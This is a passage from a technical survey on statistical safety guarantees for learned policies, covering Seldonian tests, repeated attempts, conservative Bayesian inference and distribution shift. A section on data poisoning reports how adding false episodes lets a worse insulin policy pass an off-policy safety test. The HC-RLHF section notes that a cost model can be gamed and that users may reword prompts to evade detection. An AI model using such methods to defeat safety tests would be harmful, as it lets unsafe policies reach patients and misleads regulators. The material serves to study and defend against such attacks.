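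The actual share of released policies that are over the ceiling depends on how risky the candidates are. In the running example, a candidate passes if it causes at most four harms in 1,000 episodes. The chance of passing is 2.9% if its true risk is just over 1%, and 44% if its true risk is 0.5%. Suppose 80% of candidates are just over 1% and the other 20% are at 0.5%. In 1,000 runs, about 23 of the 800 bad candidates and 88 of the 200 good ones pass. The algorithm therefore releases about 111 policies, and about one in five of them is over the ceiling. It still meets its guarantee, because it releases a policy over the ceiling in only 2.3% of runs.

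| Candidates just over the ceiling | Runs that release a policy | Released policies over the ceiling | Limit from δ / Pr(release) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 1.6% | 14% |
| 50% | 23% | 6% | 21% |
| 80% | 11% | 21% | 45% |
| 95% | 5% | 56% | 100% |

Lowering δ to 1% reduces the share of bad policies among those released from 21% to 8%. But the test then allows only two harms, and fewer than 3% of runs release a policy. More test data avoids this trade-off. With 10,000 test episodes and δ still at 1%, nearly all the good candidates pass, and fewer than 4% of the policies released are bad.

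A regulator can estimate the release rate only if developers report their refusals as well as their successes, because a single policy that passed its test doesn't show how many others failed.

### What happens after a refusal

After a refusal, people normally continue with their existing policy. Thomas and colleagues treat this outcome as acceptable by definition, and it is acceptable if the existing policy's risk is under the ceiling. Prinster and colleagues build in that condition by starting from a policy already known to be safe. A Seldonian algorithm with an absolute ceiling does not check whether the existing policy meets it.

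Suppose the existing policy has a true risk of 2% and the candidates are the same 80/20 mixture as before. The algorithm rejects the candidate in 89% of runs, so the average risk is about 1.8%. Releasing every candidate untested would have made it 0.9%. The safety test therefore doubles the average risk, and none of the increase counts as an error.

This result depends on the bad candidates being only slightly bad. If their risk were 10%, releasing every candidate would give an average risk of 8.1%. If instead the existing policy had a risk of 0.5%, the test would keep the average at about 0.5%, compared with 0.9% from releasing every candidate. So somebody should also test the existing policy against the ceiling before the first run. There is often plenty of data for this because the policy is already in use.

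If the existing policy is over the ceiling, a relative test makes more sense. Suppose the existing policy has caused 200 harms in 10,000 episodes and a candidate has caused seven in 1,000. The candidate fails the 1% ceiling. But with δ split between two exact bounds, the candidate's risk is at most about 1.4% and the existing policy's is at least about 1.7%, so refusing the candidate would keep the more dangerous policy in use. If both risks are intolerable, it may be better to stop the activity or return it to human control, provided that is safer.

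NSF can also mean either that the data show the candidate is unsafe or that there is too little data to tell. The first case calls for a new candidate and the second for more testing, so a refusal would be more useful if it included the estimated risk and its bounds.

### Repeated attempts

A developer whose candidate fails will usually try again. Suppose every candidate is just over the 1% ceiling, and each gets a fresh test of 1,000 episodes. The chance that at least one passes is 25% after ten rounds and exceeds 50% after 24. When one does pass, the regulator sees four harms in 1,000 episodes, the same result as if the first candidate had passed.

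The algorithm of the 2015 paper also runs in rounds, and its guarantee applies to each round separately. The paper stated that the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds was at most min(1, 2δ). Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to

min(1, kδ)

Dohyun P. Kim had pointed out the mistake, and the correct version was already in Thomas's doctoral thesis. With δ at 5%, the published limit stays at 10% however long the algorithm runs, while the correct limit is 50% after ten rounds and 100% after twenty.

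The corrected bound is the sum of the error rates, and Thomas notes that it may be looser than necessary. If the rounds were independent, the limit would be 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, or 40% after ten rounds. But the rounds share search data, and he does not settle whether the smaller limit still holds.

### Reusing the test data

Repeated attempts make a pass less trustworthy, especially when they reuse the same test data. Suppose a policy causes 12 harms in 1,000 test episodes. The developer changes the policy to handle those 12 episodes and runs the same test again, and it now shows no harms. If those situations make up only a tenth of the policy's risk in real use, the true risk has fallen only from 1.2% to 1.08%, which is still over the ceiling.

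Test data can influence the choice of policy even if the developer never looks at them. In the incremental algorithm, test results determine which policy runs next, that policy generates new search data, and the search data determine the next candidate. The old test episodes have therefore helped choose the policy they are used to test. Thomas and colleagues compare this to using one experiment both to choose a hypothesis and to confirm it. A stricter version of the algorithm avoids the problem by emptying the test set after every change of policy.

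Fresh data solve the problem of reuse, but the chances of error in successive rounds still add up. To limit the total, the developer has to divide δ among the rounds. If the number of rounds is unknown, the first can receive half of δ, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, because these shares never add up to more than δ. Each halving requires relatively few extra episodes. With a 1% ceiling, a total δ of 5% and no observed harms, the first round needs 368 episodes and each later round needs about 69 more than the one before. The tenth needs 988, compared with 299 for a single test at the full 5%.

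### Gradual deterioration

Repeated updates can make a system worse even when every test result is correct. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting manufacturers update approved software under a procedure agreed in advance. The FDA had previously approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval.

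An update counted as acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on any other. A simulated manufacturer exploited this margin. Each new diagnostic model lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). Each update was acceptable on its own, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so twenty approved updates would lower each measure by 12.5 points.

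A rule that compared each model only with the latest approved one consistently allowed this deterioration, which statisticians call "bio-creep". The term comes from trials in which a new drug only has to be shown to be not much worse than an existing one. Comparing each update with every previously approved model brought the deterioration under control.

An absolute risk ceiling limits such a decline, because a policy with a risk of 1.2% exceeds a 1% ceiling however many updates came before it. But the ceiling still allows a policy with a risk of 0.9% to replace one with a risk of 0.3%. Feng and colleagues saw something similar when they compared updates only with the original model. The approved models alternately improved and declined along with the proposed ones.

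They also proposed two ways to count errors in a long series of approvals:

- The bad approval count is the expected number of bad approvals within a window of recent rounds. Each test spends part of an error budget and returns it when the test leaves the window. In the simulations the limit was 0.2 per 15 rounds, which still permits about two bad approvals in 150 rounds.
- The bad approval ratio divides bad approvals by one plus the number of proven improvements. A manufacturer that keeps producing better models earns a larger error budget.

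They chose not to divide by the total number of approvals, because a manufacturer could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two equally acceptable models. Both methods depend on new monitoring data for the tests and limit errors over a whole series of decisions, which suits a frequently updated product better than a separate δ for each update. The length of the window matters for the bad approval count, because with an unlimited window its budget would never be restored and the procedure would eventually lose almost all ability to approve anything.

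### Tests that allow repeated looks

A developer may also want to keep testing the same policy and stop as soon as the evidence is good enough. With an ordinary 95% bound, recalculated after every episode for long enough, a policy only slightly over the ceiling would almost certainly pass at some point. An anytime-valid test prevents this. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) defines the underlying tool, a confidence sequence, as a series of intervals with

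Pr(μ ∈ Cₙ for all n ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − α

Here μ is the true average, Cₙ is the interval after n observations and α corresponds to δ. The bets described earlier are one way to build the sequence of intervals. The gambler's money is an example of an e-process, and it is unlikely ever to reach 1/δ if the policy's risk is above the ceiling.

*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to a small language model trained as a policy. Its certificate uses 2,000 verified episodes and keeps the highest lower bound on performance reached so far. This is valid because all the bounds hold simultaneously with the required probability. With ordinary bounds, choosing the highest of 2,000 would favor those that were too high by chance. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) calculates similar sequences of bounds for policies that nobody has run, using logged data from other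 policies.

These methods let a developer check one policy many times, but their error guarantee doesn't automatically extend to testing many policies. If a developer runs a separate e-process for each of ten bad policies, the chance that at least one reaches 20 can be as high as 50%. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), which covers agents that update themselves, therefore accumulates evidence separately for each version of the policy. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) assigns a separate error rate to each threshold in each period of use.

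*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) tests many candidate safety margins against the same threshold, 1/δ, without increasing the error rate. It guarantees only that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every certified margin met its risk limit at some time before certification. A margin may not meet the limit at the time of certification, so the method adds a buffer before using it for control. Margins are also ordered, since an error that exceeds a wide margin exceeds every narrower one. Unrelated policies have no such order, so testing them all against 1/δ may increase the error rate.

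### How large a breach could be

The Seldonian constraint limits how often a policy exceeds the ceiling, but not by how much. A regulator who has only a claim and a level of confidence in it may have to allow for the worst case. Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and their colleagues worked out the consequences for a single system.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from an argument used in the licensing of Sizewell B. The software of the plant's main protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. Some of the reasoning was roughly that, because they were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, they could treat a weaker claim of 1 in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues asked how much confidence this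 step requires.

Let P be the unknown probability of failure. An expert believes that P is at most y and has a remaining doubt of x, so

Pr(P ≤ y) = 1 − x

The expert says nothing else about P. The expected value of P is highest if all the belief below y sits exactly at y and all the doubt sits at 1, meaning certain failure. This gives

E[P] ≤ y(1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy

For 95% confidence in a 1% ceiling, y is 0.01 and x is 0.05, and the worst-case expected risk is

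0.01 × 0.95 + 0.05 = 0.0595

or 5.95%, almost six times the ceiling. The same sum gave the worst average over many data sets earlier. Now it describes what someone could have to believe about one policy. It also assumes that the doubt really is 5%. If it is 21%, as among the released policies in the 80/20 example, the result is 21.8%.

The formula treats x and y alike, so one percentage point of doubt is as costly as one percentage point of claimed risk. To be able to treat 1 in 1,000 as certain on the strength of a claim of 1 in 10,000, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in that claim. To bring the expected risk back to 1%, the claimed risk must satisfy

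y = (0.01 − x) / (1 − x)

| Confidence in the claim | Highest claimed risk that works | Harmless test episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.90% | 764 |
| 99.5% | 0.50% | 1,052 |
| 99.1% | 0.10% | about 4,700 |
| 99.01% | 0.01% | about 46,000 |
| 99% or less | None | No test is enough |

The last column is based on the exact bound and on the assumption that the regulator accepts its confidence level as a degree of belief. The combination that needs the fewest harmless episodes takes about 760, roughly two and a half times as many as 95% confidence that the risk is at most 1%. Reducing the doubt takes far fewer episodes than claiming an extremely low risk.

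A direct test makes the worst case far less plausible. In the running example, a policy with a true risk of 2% has less than one chance in 60,000 of causing four or fewer harms in 1,000 episodes. Nearly all policies that pass by mistake therefore have a risk just above the ceiling, and one that always does harm can't pass. The 5.95% matters more when the regulator sees the claim but not the data, or when the test itself is in doubt. If a simulator never produces the situations in which a policy is dangerous, passing the test doesn't rule out a very high risk.

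Bishop and colleagues show how quickly real experience reduces the worst-case expected risk. Suppose other evidence makes an assessor 95% confident in the 1% ceiling before the test. Bishop and colleagues' method puts this risk at 5.95% at the start, 1.18% after ten harmless episodes and 1.02% after 100. This evidence must not include the test episodes, or the assessor would be counting them twice.

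Unless the expert gives some probability to the system having no faults, the figure never falls below 1%, however long the test, because the worst case keeps the expert's belief exactly at the ceiling. Giving some probability to faultlessness may be reasonable for a very simple, formally verified program, but it is hard to justify for a learned policy that doses insulin for an unpredictable human body.

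### Belief about a single policy

Bayesian statistics answers the regulator's question directly. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a distribution of belief over the possible values of the true risk, and updates it with the test results. This gives a posterior probability that the risk of this particular policy is at most 1%. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) stresses that Bayesian confidence and repeated-sampling confidence have "radically different meanings", even though people use both to make decisions.

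In the running example, the answer depends heavily on the prior:

| Belief before the test | Confidence in 1% after four harms | After no harms |
|---|---|---|
| Every risk from 0% to 100% equally likely | 97% | Above 99.9% |
| 80% just over 1%, 20% at 0.5% | 70% | 97.5% |
| 20% just over 1%, 80% at 0.5% | 97% | 99.8% |

With the second prior, the policy that barely passed has a 30% chance of being over the ceiling. This is higher than the 21% average for all released policies because that average includes policies with fewer harms. The Seldonian decision is the same for zero harms and for four, but a Bayesian can tell the regulator that zero harms is much stronger evidence that the policy is under the ceiling.

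Before any data arrive, the uniform prior implies a 99% belief that the policy's risk is over a 1% ceiling, and it gives a risk of 90% the same weight as a risk of 0.9%. Few assessors would believe that about a policy submitted for approval, so the prior is not neutral, even though it agrees closely with the exact bound. The choice of prior matters a great deal when a test shows few or no failures, and the 2019 paper warns that unsupported assumptions about the prior "risk dangerously unsound reasoning".

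### Conservative Bayesian inference

Experts can seldom describe a complete prior, but they may be willing to commit to one point on it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of being 80% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Infinitely many priors fit such a statement. Conservative Bayesian inference, which grew out of the work of Bishop and colleagues, uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

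Suppose an assessor has a prior confidence θ that a policy's risk is at most 0.5%, and the test shows no harm in n episodes. The conclusion is least favourable if the belief θ sits exactly at 0.5% and the rest sits just above the 1% ceiling, where bad policies are hardest to detect. The posterior confidence in the ceiling is then at least

θ × 0.995ⁿ / (θ × 0.995ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.99ⁿ)

With θ at 20%, this is the 80/20 mixture from the beginning of the section, so that example is also the worst case for a sceptical assessor. The number of harmless episodes required for 95% confidence changes greatly with θ:

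| Prior confidence that the risk is at most 0.5% | Harmless episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 860 |
| 50% | 585 |
| 80% | 310 |
| 90% | 149 |

The ordinary calculation requires 299 test episodes, which is more than the conservative method requires for assessors with a prior confidence above about 81% and fewer than it requires for everyone else. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the conservative method could reduce road testing of self-driving cars to a feasible amount if confidence is already relatively high. It matters as much to a regulator that a sceptic should want nearly three times as many test episodes as the usual 95% rule requires.

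The method makes conservative assumptions only about the parts of the prior that the expert does not specify. If the expert is overconfident about θ, the resulting confidence will be too high. The track record of the developer's earlier policies would support θ better than a general impression of the developer's competence.

Later work applies the approach to less certain evidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for an assessor who is unsure whether one failure changes the chance of another. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers classifiers that can fail by giving false positives or false negatives. It derives the smallest justified confidence both when the assessor knows which kind of failure occurred and when the records do not distinguish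 the two kinds.

### Using belief to learn a policy

Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, build Bayesian confidence into the learning process. Their method, PSyCo, asks the user for a required probability that an episode is safe and a required confidence in that probability. It starts from a uniform prior and works in two stages:

1. During learning, it tracks its confidence that the policy meets the safety requirement. While confidence is below the required level, it changes the policy only to reduce costs. As confidence rises above that level, it gives more weight to reward.
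2. Once the policy is fixed, it runs new episodes until it is confident enough either that the policy meets the requirement or that it does not.

Unlike NSF, the second stage therefore distinguishes an unsafe policy from one with too little evidence. It also avoids a weakness of the first stage, where the policy keeps changing while the data accumulate. Belzner and Wirsing warn that, because of this, confidence figures from learning need careful interpretation.

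In one experiment, an agent had to follow a randomly moving particle without getting too close. It had to succeed in 85% of episodes, with 98% confidence. The share of safe episodes settled just above 85%, and confidence generally rose during training, although the method could still produce policies that broke the requirement. A version that used the estimated probability without requiring any confidence in it was more cautious than necessary and earned less reward. Ignoring uncertainty therefore does not always make a policy too risky, but the comparison covers only one simple task and 12 repetitions.

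The stopping rule is less reliable as a limit on errors. Belzner and Wirsing want the rates of false acceptance and false rejection to be at most one minus the required confidence, which is 2% here. With the uniform prior, a policy is accepted if its first 24 episodes are all safe. A policy just below the 85% requirement achieves this about 2% of the time, and if it doesn't, it can still pass later in the same test, so its total chance of acceptance is above 2%. An anytime-valid test would control this error for every policy, while the Bayesian rule controls it only on average over policies distributed as the prior assumes.

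The prior causes a more serious problem at low ceilings. Suppose the user requires 99% of episodes to be safe, with 95% confidence. After one harmless episode, the uniform prior still gives a 98% probability that the policy fails the requirement, so PSyCo's stopping rule would immediately reject even a perfect policy. The user would need a prior that gives more weight to low risks, and would have to defend it to the regulator.

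*SMC-ES* (2026), a later method for learning verified policies, defines success without a prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a policy whose chance of a safety violation or a reward below a stated minimum is at most ε. This removes the argument over priors, but the regulator again has a guarantee about the algorithm, not about the specific policy it returned.

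## Uncertainty that the confidence level leaves out

The confidence level accounts only for the possibility that, by chance, the test episodes contain fewer harms than the policy would normally cause. The calculation assumes that the test conditions match real use, that the recorded cost measures the harm the user cares about, and that the records are correct. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a policy can complete a million test episodes with no recorded harm and still exceed the risk ceiling.

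An algorithm that learns from past data depends on the future resembling the past. In their 2015 work on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues therefore assume stationarity, meaning that the starting situations, the effects of actions and the rewards all follow fixed probabilities. If a real application doesn't fit this description exactly, their guarantees are "only approximate". They add that in a changing environment, the t-test's false assumption of normality may be minor compared with the false assumption of stationarity.

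### A different mix of people

In the running example, a policy with four harms in 1,000 episodes passes the test for a 1% ceiling. Suppose 900 of those episodes involved adults and 100 involved children, with two harms in each group. The estimated risk is then about 0.22% for adults and 2% for children. If half of the patients in real use are children, the overall estimate rises from 0.4% to 1.1%, even though the policy and the risk within each group are the same.

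Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, extend Seldonian algorithms to this situation. Their method, Shifty, assumes that the groups' shares of the population may change but that people within each group stay the same. When the constraint covers everyone, it gives each test record the weight

w = group's share in real use / group's share in the test data

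and calculates the upper bound from the weighted records. A user who doesn't know the future shares can supply a range for each group. Shifty then uses the highest bound that any mix within those ranges would give.

Suppose the user expects children to make up between 10% and 30% of patients. At 30%, the estimated risk is 0.76%, and the upper bound from Student's t, which Giguere and colleagues use, is about 1.5%, so the policy fails. For the policy to pass, the user would have to rule out a share of children above about 18%.

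Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on US census records and on the Brazilian student data. In the census experiment, the algorithms predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Their predictions had to be fair to Black and white people even if the proportion of women changed after training. Earlier methods, including ordinary Seldonian algorithms, sometimes broke the fairness constraints after the shift, while Shifty did not. With enough data, Shifty was also as accurate as the methods without guarantees, and it rarely returned "No Solution Found" (NSF).

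The researchers created these shifts by resampling, so the assumptions were true by design. The experiments show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold in practice. Giguere and colleagues warn that the guarantee may fail if the user picks the wrong attribute or range. In the insulin example, it would fail if the children who arrived later had less stable diabetes than those in the test.

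In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) later measured how quickly a model's predictions can change as the make-up of protected groups changes. The resulting fairness guarantees also cover a range of possible populations, so the user doesn't need to know which one the model will be used on.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) measures the downside of such repairs for systems that answer only when they are confident enough. One of its data sets, CLINC, contains requests to a virtual assistant, including some it isn't designed to handle. When the share of unsupported requests rose to 30%, only 75.3% of the answers given under the old policy were right. Exact reweighting raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests.

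Reweighting doesn't help if the same inputs start to produce different outcomes. For example, a new medicine might change how patients respond to insulin while their ages, meals and blood sugar readings look the same. In *Available Guardrails*, a 5% shift of this kind required fresh labelled data, and restoring precision to 91.3% cut the share of requests answered roughly in half. After a 10% shift, the recalibrated system stopped answering altogether. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

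### Effects that take years to appear

Some harms appear long after the decision that caused them. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that uses a classifier to predict who will repay a loan. The bank wants to avoid harming a disadvantaged group in the long run, which it measures by applicants' savings rates two years after the decision.

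Their algorithm, ELF, doesn't need a theory of how loans affect savings. It uses records of past decisions and their results, and reweights them to estimate what a new classifier would have caused. It then applies the usual safety test to the constraint

g = τ − E[I | the applicant is in the protected group]

Here I is the applicant's later savings rate and τ is the lowest acceptable average, perhaps the average under the old classifier. ELF replaces a known formula for delayed effects with three assumptions:

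- A prediction depends only on the applicant's recorded features.
- A given decision has the same effect on a given kind of applicant, whichever classifier makes it.
- The old classifier sometimes made every decision that the new one might make.

The second assumption could fail if the new classifier approves far more loans. One extra loan in a town has little effect on other people, but thousands could raise house prices and change how each loan affects the borrower.

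ELF also assumes stationarity, which is harder to defend when outcomes take years to observe. A bank that tests a classifier in 2026 on two-year outcomes has to use decisions from 2024 or earlier. A longer follow-up captures more of the delayed harm but requires older data. Weber and colleagues warn that changes can compound over such periods, and they leave guarantees under changing conditions to future work.

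### When the environment keeps changing

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, replace stationarity with the assumption that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend. Their examples include a patient's changing response to treatment and the wear on a robot's motor. Their method, SPIN, tests how a policy will perform in a future episode:

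1. It uses importance sampling to estimate how the new policy would have performed in each past episode.
2. It fits a smooth curve to these estimates and extends it to the future episode. The curve is a weighted sum of fixed shapes, such as sine waves. An ordinary safety test amounts to fitting a flat line.
3. It measures the uncertainty of the forecast with a "wild bootstrap". This means randomly reversing the signs of the gaps between the estimates and the curve, fitting the curve again, and repeating the process many times.
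4. It does the same for the existing policy and switches only if the new policy's lower bound is above the existing policy's upper bound.

Chandak and colleagues first considered assuming only that the environment's rules change slowly. That assumption was too weak, because small changes in the rules can build up within an episode and cause large swings in performance.

They tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose user had seasonal tastes. The permitted error rate was 5%, and an error meant switching to a policy that was worse than the existing one:

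| Speed of change | Ordinary safety test | SPIN | Forecasts without a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Slow | 19.8% | 4.7% | 37.6% |
| Medium | 15.3% | 6.4% | 40.2% |
| Fast | 11.9% | 6.6% | 38.6% |

The ordinary test did worst when change was slow. Fast change makes past results vary so much that the confidence interval widens and the algorithm usually keeps the existing policy. Slow change leaves the interval narrow, so the algorithm switches to a new policy based on outdated results. A user therefore can't safely assume stationarity just because conditions change gradually.

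SPIN's error rate slightly exceeded the 5% target at the two higher speeds. Its confidence intervals are guaranteed only as the number of episodes grows, and it reuses test data. In an environment that didn't change, it improved performance less than the ordinary test did. In a diabetes simulation where the patient's sensitivity to insulin varied, both methods achieved similar average improvements, but only SPIN kept its error rate near the target.

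SPIN assumes that the trend has no sudden breaks, such as those caused by damage to a robot or an upgrade of its sensors. It also assumes that the policy's own actions don't cause the change. An insulin policy could violate the second assumption if patients ate more freely because they trusted it.

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) deals with change that the controller itself causes in an electricity grid, which must keep working if any single component fails. To save time, the operator checks only some of the possible failures and needs assurance that the rest are safe to skip. But the controller determines how the grid is running, so historical data come from different conditions. Reweighting the data would require knowing how the new conditions differ from the old ones, which the operator doesn't know. The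 proposed solution is to audit a fresh random sample under the new conditions. This suits a grid because checking a simulated failure harms nobody, but auditing an insulin policy in the same way would require a new trial on patients.

Another approach is to put an allowance for change into the safety test. *InvEvolve* (2026), which uses language models to write rules for managing stock, replays past data to test each rule and allows for the worst expected mismatch between the replay and real use. For a risk ceiling d, the same approach gives

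U + ξ ≤ d

where U is the upper confidence bound and ξ the largest increase in risk that the change could cause. With four harms in 1,000, U is 0.91%, so a 1% ceiling leaves only 0.09 percentage points for ξ. With no harms, U is 0.30% and ξ can be as high as 0.70 points. The difficulty is justifying a value for ξ, since the test data contain no information about conditions that haven't occurred yet.

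*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a diabetes simulator for testing whether policies that were safe in training remain safe for different patients. It also proposes a shield that runs after release, forecasting the effects of each action and blocking those that look unsafe. The shield works with existing policies without retraining them, but the paper warns against relying on it too heavily because its forecasts may fail for events the model doesn't cover.

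### A learned score in place of harm

The language-model method of Chittepu and colleagues, HC-RLHF, puts a bound on the average score from a learned cost model. Its constraint is

g = E[C(x, y)] − τ

where x is a prompt, y the language model's answer, C the cost model and τ the threshold. The proof requires the test scores to give an unbiased estimate of g. They do so automatically, because g is defined by the average of those same scores. The guarantee would hold even if the cost model had learned nothing about harm.

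The cost model learns from people's judgements about which of two answers is more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues fit it to

Pr(people judge y₁ more harmful than y₂) = σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂))

where σ converts the difference between the scores into a probability. Adding 5 to every score would fit the judgements equally well, but it could move a language model from the safe side of the threshold to the unsafe side. Safe RLHF, the method they build on, adds training terms that push the scores of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out. A threshold of 0 therefore doesn't correspond to any definite amount of harm until somebody calibrates it.

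The measured error rate, zero failures in 30 trials, also comes from the cost model's scores. GPT-4's comparisons don't depend on the cost model, but they only show which of two answers is better, not whether either is harmful.

Training probably makes the problem worse. The language model learns to produce answers with low cost scores, which favors harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless. Testing on new prompts can't correct this, because the same cost model scores the new answers.

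If harm and scores are on the same scale, the error can be included by splitting the true risk into two parts:

true risk = average score + average of (harm − score)

The cost model can calculate the first part for many answers with little compute. The second part requires people to judge a random sample of the candidate's own answers. The user gives each part half of δ, calculates an upper bound for each, and adds the two bounds.

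For example, suppose the cost model labels each answer as harmful or not, and it flags 40 of the candidate's 10,000 answers. Using half of a 5% δ, the upper bound on the share of flagged answers is 0.54%. People then review 1,000 random answers and find no harmful ones that the cost model missed. Using the other half of δ, the upper bound on the share of missed harms is 0.37%. The two bounds add up to 0.91%, so the candidate passes a 1% ceiling. If the reviewers had found one missed harm, the total would have been 1.10%, and the candidate would have failed.

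The cost model saves little or no human work here. If its flags were right, people judging the same 1,000 answers directly would have found about four harmful ones, which also gives an exact bound of 0.91%. If the cost model may be wrong in any way, any method needs at least 299 human judgements to establish a 1% ceiling at 95% confidence. Using fewer requires assuming a limit on the cost model's error, which raises the same difficulty as choosing ξ. The human judges can also be wrong, in which case the bound applies to what they consider harmful.

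HC-RLHF also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts after release as before. Chittepu and colleagues point out that harmful prompts may become more common and that users may reword requests to avoid detection. Some of these users will look for prompts that the test didn't cover, so the change won't be random.

### Errors in the records

In the running example, one unrecorded harm is enough to change the result, because the policy passes with four harms but fails with five. If the user believes that at most one harm went unrecorded, they can add one to the count as a precaution before calculating the bound. The policy would then pass only with three or fewer recorded harms.

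Off-policy tests are more fragile because a few records can receive most of the weight. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, studied the worst case, in which an attacker adds false episodes to the data to make a bad policy pass. They chose this case because a test that withstands an attacker will also withstand accidental errors. Such errors are common in practice. One project on treating sepsis, for example, used data from doctors' handwritten notes.

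Ozisik and Thomas ran two versions of the safety test on 1,500 genuine episodes from a diabetes simulation. The new policy was clearly worse than the existing one, performing at about 0.145 compared with 0.218. The test based on weighted importance sampling approved it after an attacker added one false episode, and the test based on ordinary importance sampling approved it after 49, about 3% of the enlarged data set. The attack took the same numbers of false episodes in a simple grid navigation task. Ozisik and Thomas note that a misconfigured insulin pump could produce 49 bad records in a morning.

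Weighted importance sampling is more accurate, so its bound starts closer to the level needed to pass and a smaller change can push it over. These results therefore don't mean that ordinary importance sampling is more secure.

A defence called Panacea limits how much weight any episode can have. The user specifies the largest number of corrupt records to protect against and how far those records may raise the performance bound, and the algorithm calculates the limit from these. In the diabetes simulation, a strict setting raised the number of false episodes needed to defeat the weighted test from 1 to 65. With a lax setting, one false episode was still enough. Strict limits also reduce the influence of genuine episodes, so the algorithm keeps the existing policy more often.

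In the experiments, Panacea received the actual number of false episodes, which a real user wouldn't know. Ozisik and Thomas suggest estimating this number from the known error rates of the systems that process the data. This is reasonable for accidental errors, but an attacker has no fixed error rate.

### Harms nobody listed

In their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues exclude the problem of "avoiding undesirable behavior that the user never considered". Their algorithms can only limit harms for which the user has supplied a measure, g. Lowering δ or collecting more data does not protect against harms without such a measure.

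The insulin experiment shows that the result depends heavily on which outcomes the doctor lists. Prohibiting any increase in high blood sugar left the algorithm with no treatment to release. A doctor who had listed only low blood sugar would have received a new treatment and a valid guarantee, with no warning that high blood sugar might increase.

The researchers already knew about high blood sugar, but sometimes a whole field overlooks a harm. Weber and colleagues describe earlier work showing that classifiers can satisfy the usual fairness criteria and still leave a disadvantaged group worse off in the long term. Those criteria covered only the predictions, so testing them more strictly wouldn't have revealed the problem.

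Once somebody recognises a new harm, the user can add a constraint for it and retest the policy, provided the records contain the necessary information. A broad measure can catch some harms earlier. For an insulin policy, counting every hospital admission would include those caused by side effects that nobody predicted. It would also include unrelated admissions, such as those for broken legs, which could account for much of the risk that a low ceiling allows. A relative constraint, which compares two policies, would suit such a measure better because unrelated admissions should be about equally common under both.

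### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

Nuclear regulators distinguish between several kinds of uncertainty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains how to handle them in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (NUREG-1855, published in 2009 and revised in 2017). A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates a plant's risk by combining the probabilities of the equipment failures and human errors that could lead to an accident.

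The NRC first separates randomness in events, called aleatory uncertainty, from lack of knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty. Whether a patient will have low blood sugar on a particular day is partly random, and a policy's true risk already includes this randomness. Uncertainty about the true risk itself is epistemic. The NRC divides epistemic uncertainty into three types, which apply to learned policies as follows:

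| Type | Example in a nuclear plant | Examples for a learned policy | What δ covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | How often a valve fails | The policy's risk under test conditions; the share of children among future patients | Sampling error in the estimated risk |
| Model | How a coolant pump's seal leaks | Whether conditions stay the same; whether scores measure harm | Nothing |
| Completeness | A hazard outside the scope of the analysis | A harm nobody listed; a situation missing from the test | Nothing |

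Even for parameters, δ covers only part of the uncertainty. The future share of children is a parameter, but the user supplies it as a range, and δ doesn't include the chance that the range is wrong. Corrupt records can also distort an estimate by more than its confidence interval allows.

The boundaries between the types aren't always clear. At one point in its guidance, the NRC classifies leaving a hazard out of the calculation as model uncertainty, although completeness uncertainty also covers omissions. For a learned policy, more test episodes of the same kind reduce only the sampling error. For completeness uncertainty, the NRC also relies on monitoring and corrective action after a decision.

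Suppose an assessor treats δ as a degree of doubt, is 90% sure that all the test's assumptions hold, and has no other evidence that the policy is safe if they don't. With δ at 5%, the assessor can justify only 85% confidence that the policy is under the ceiling. Reducing δ to 0.1% increases the number of harmless episodes needed for a 1% ceiling from 299 to 688, but raises the justified confidence only to 89.9%. Further testing under the same assumptions cannot raise it above 90%.

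## What regulators ask for when risk is uncertain

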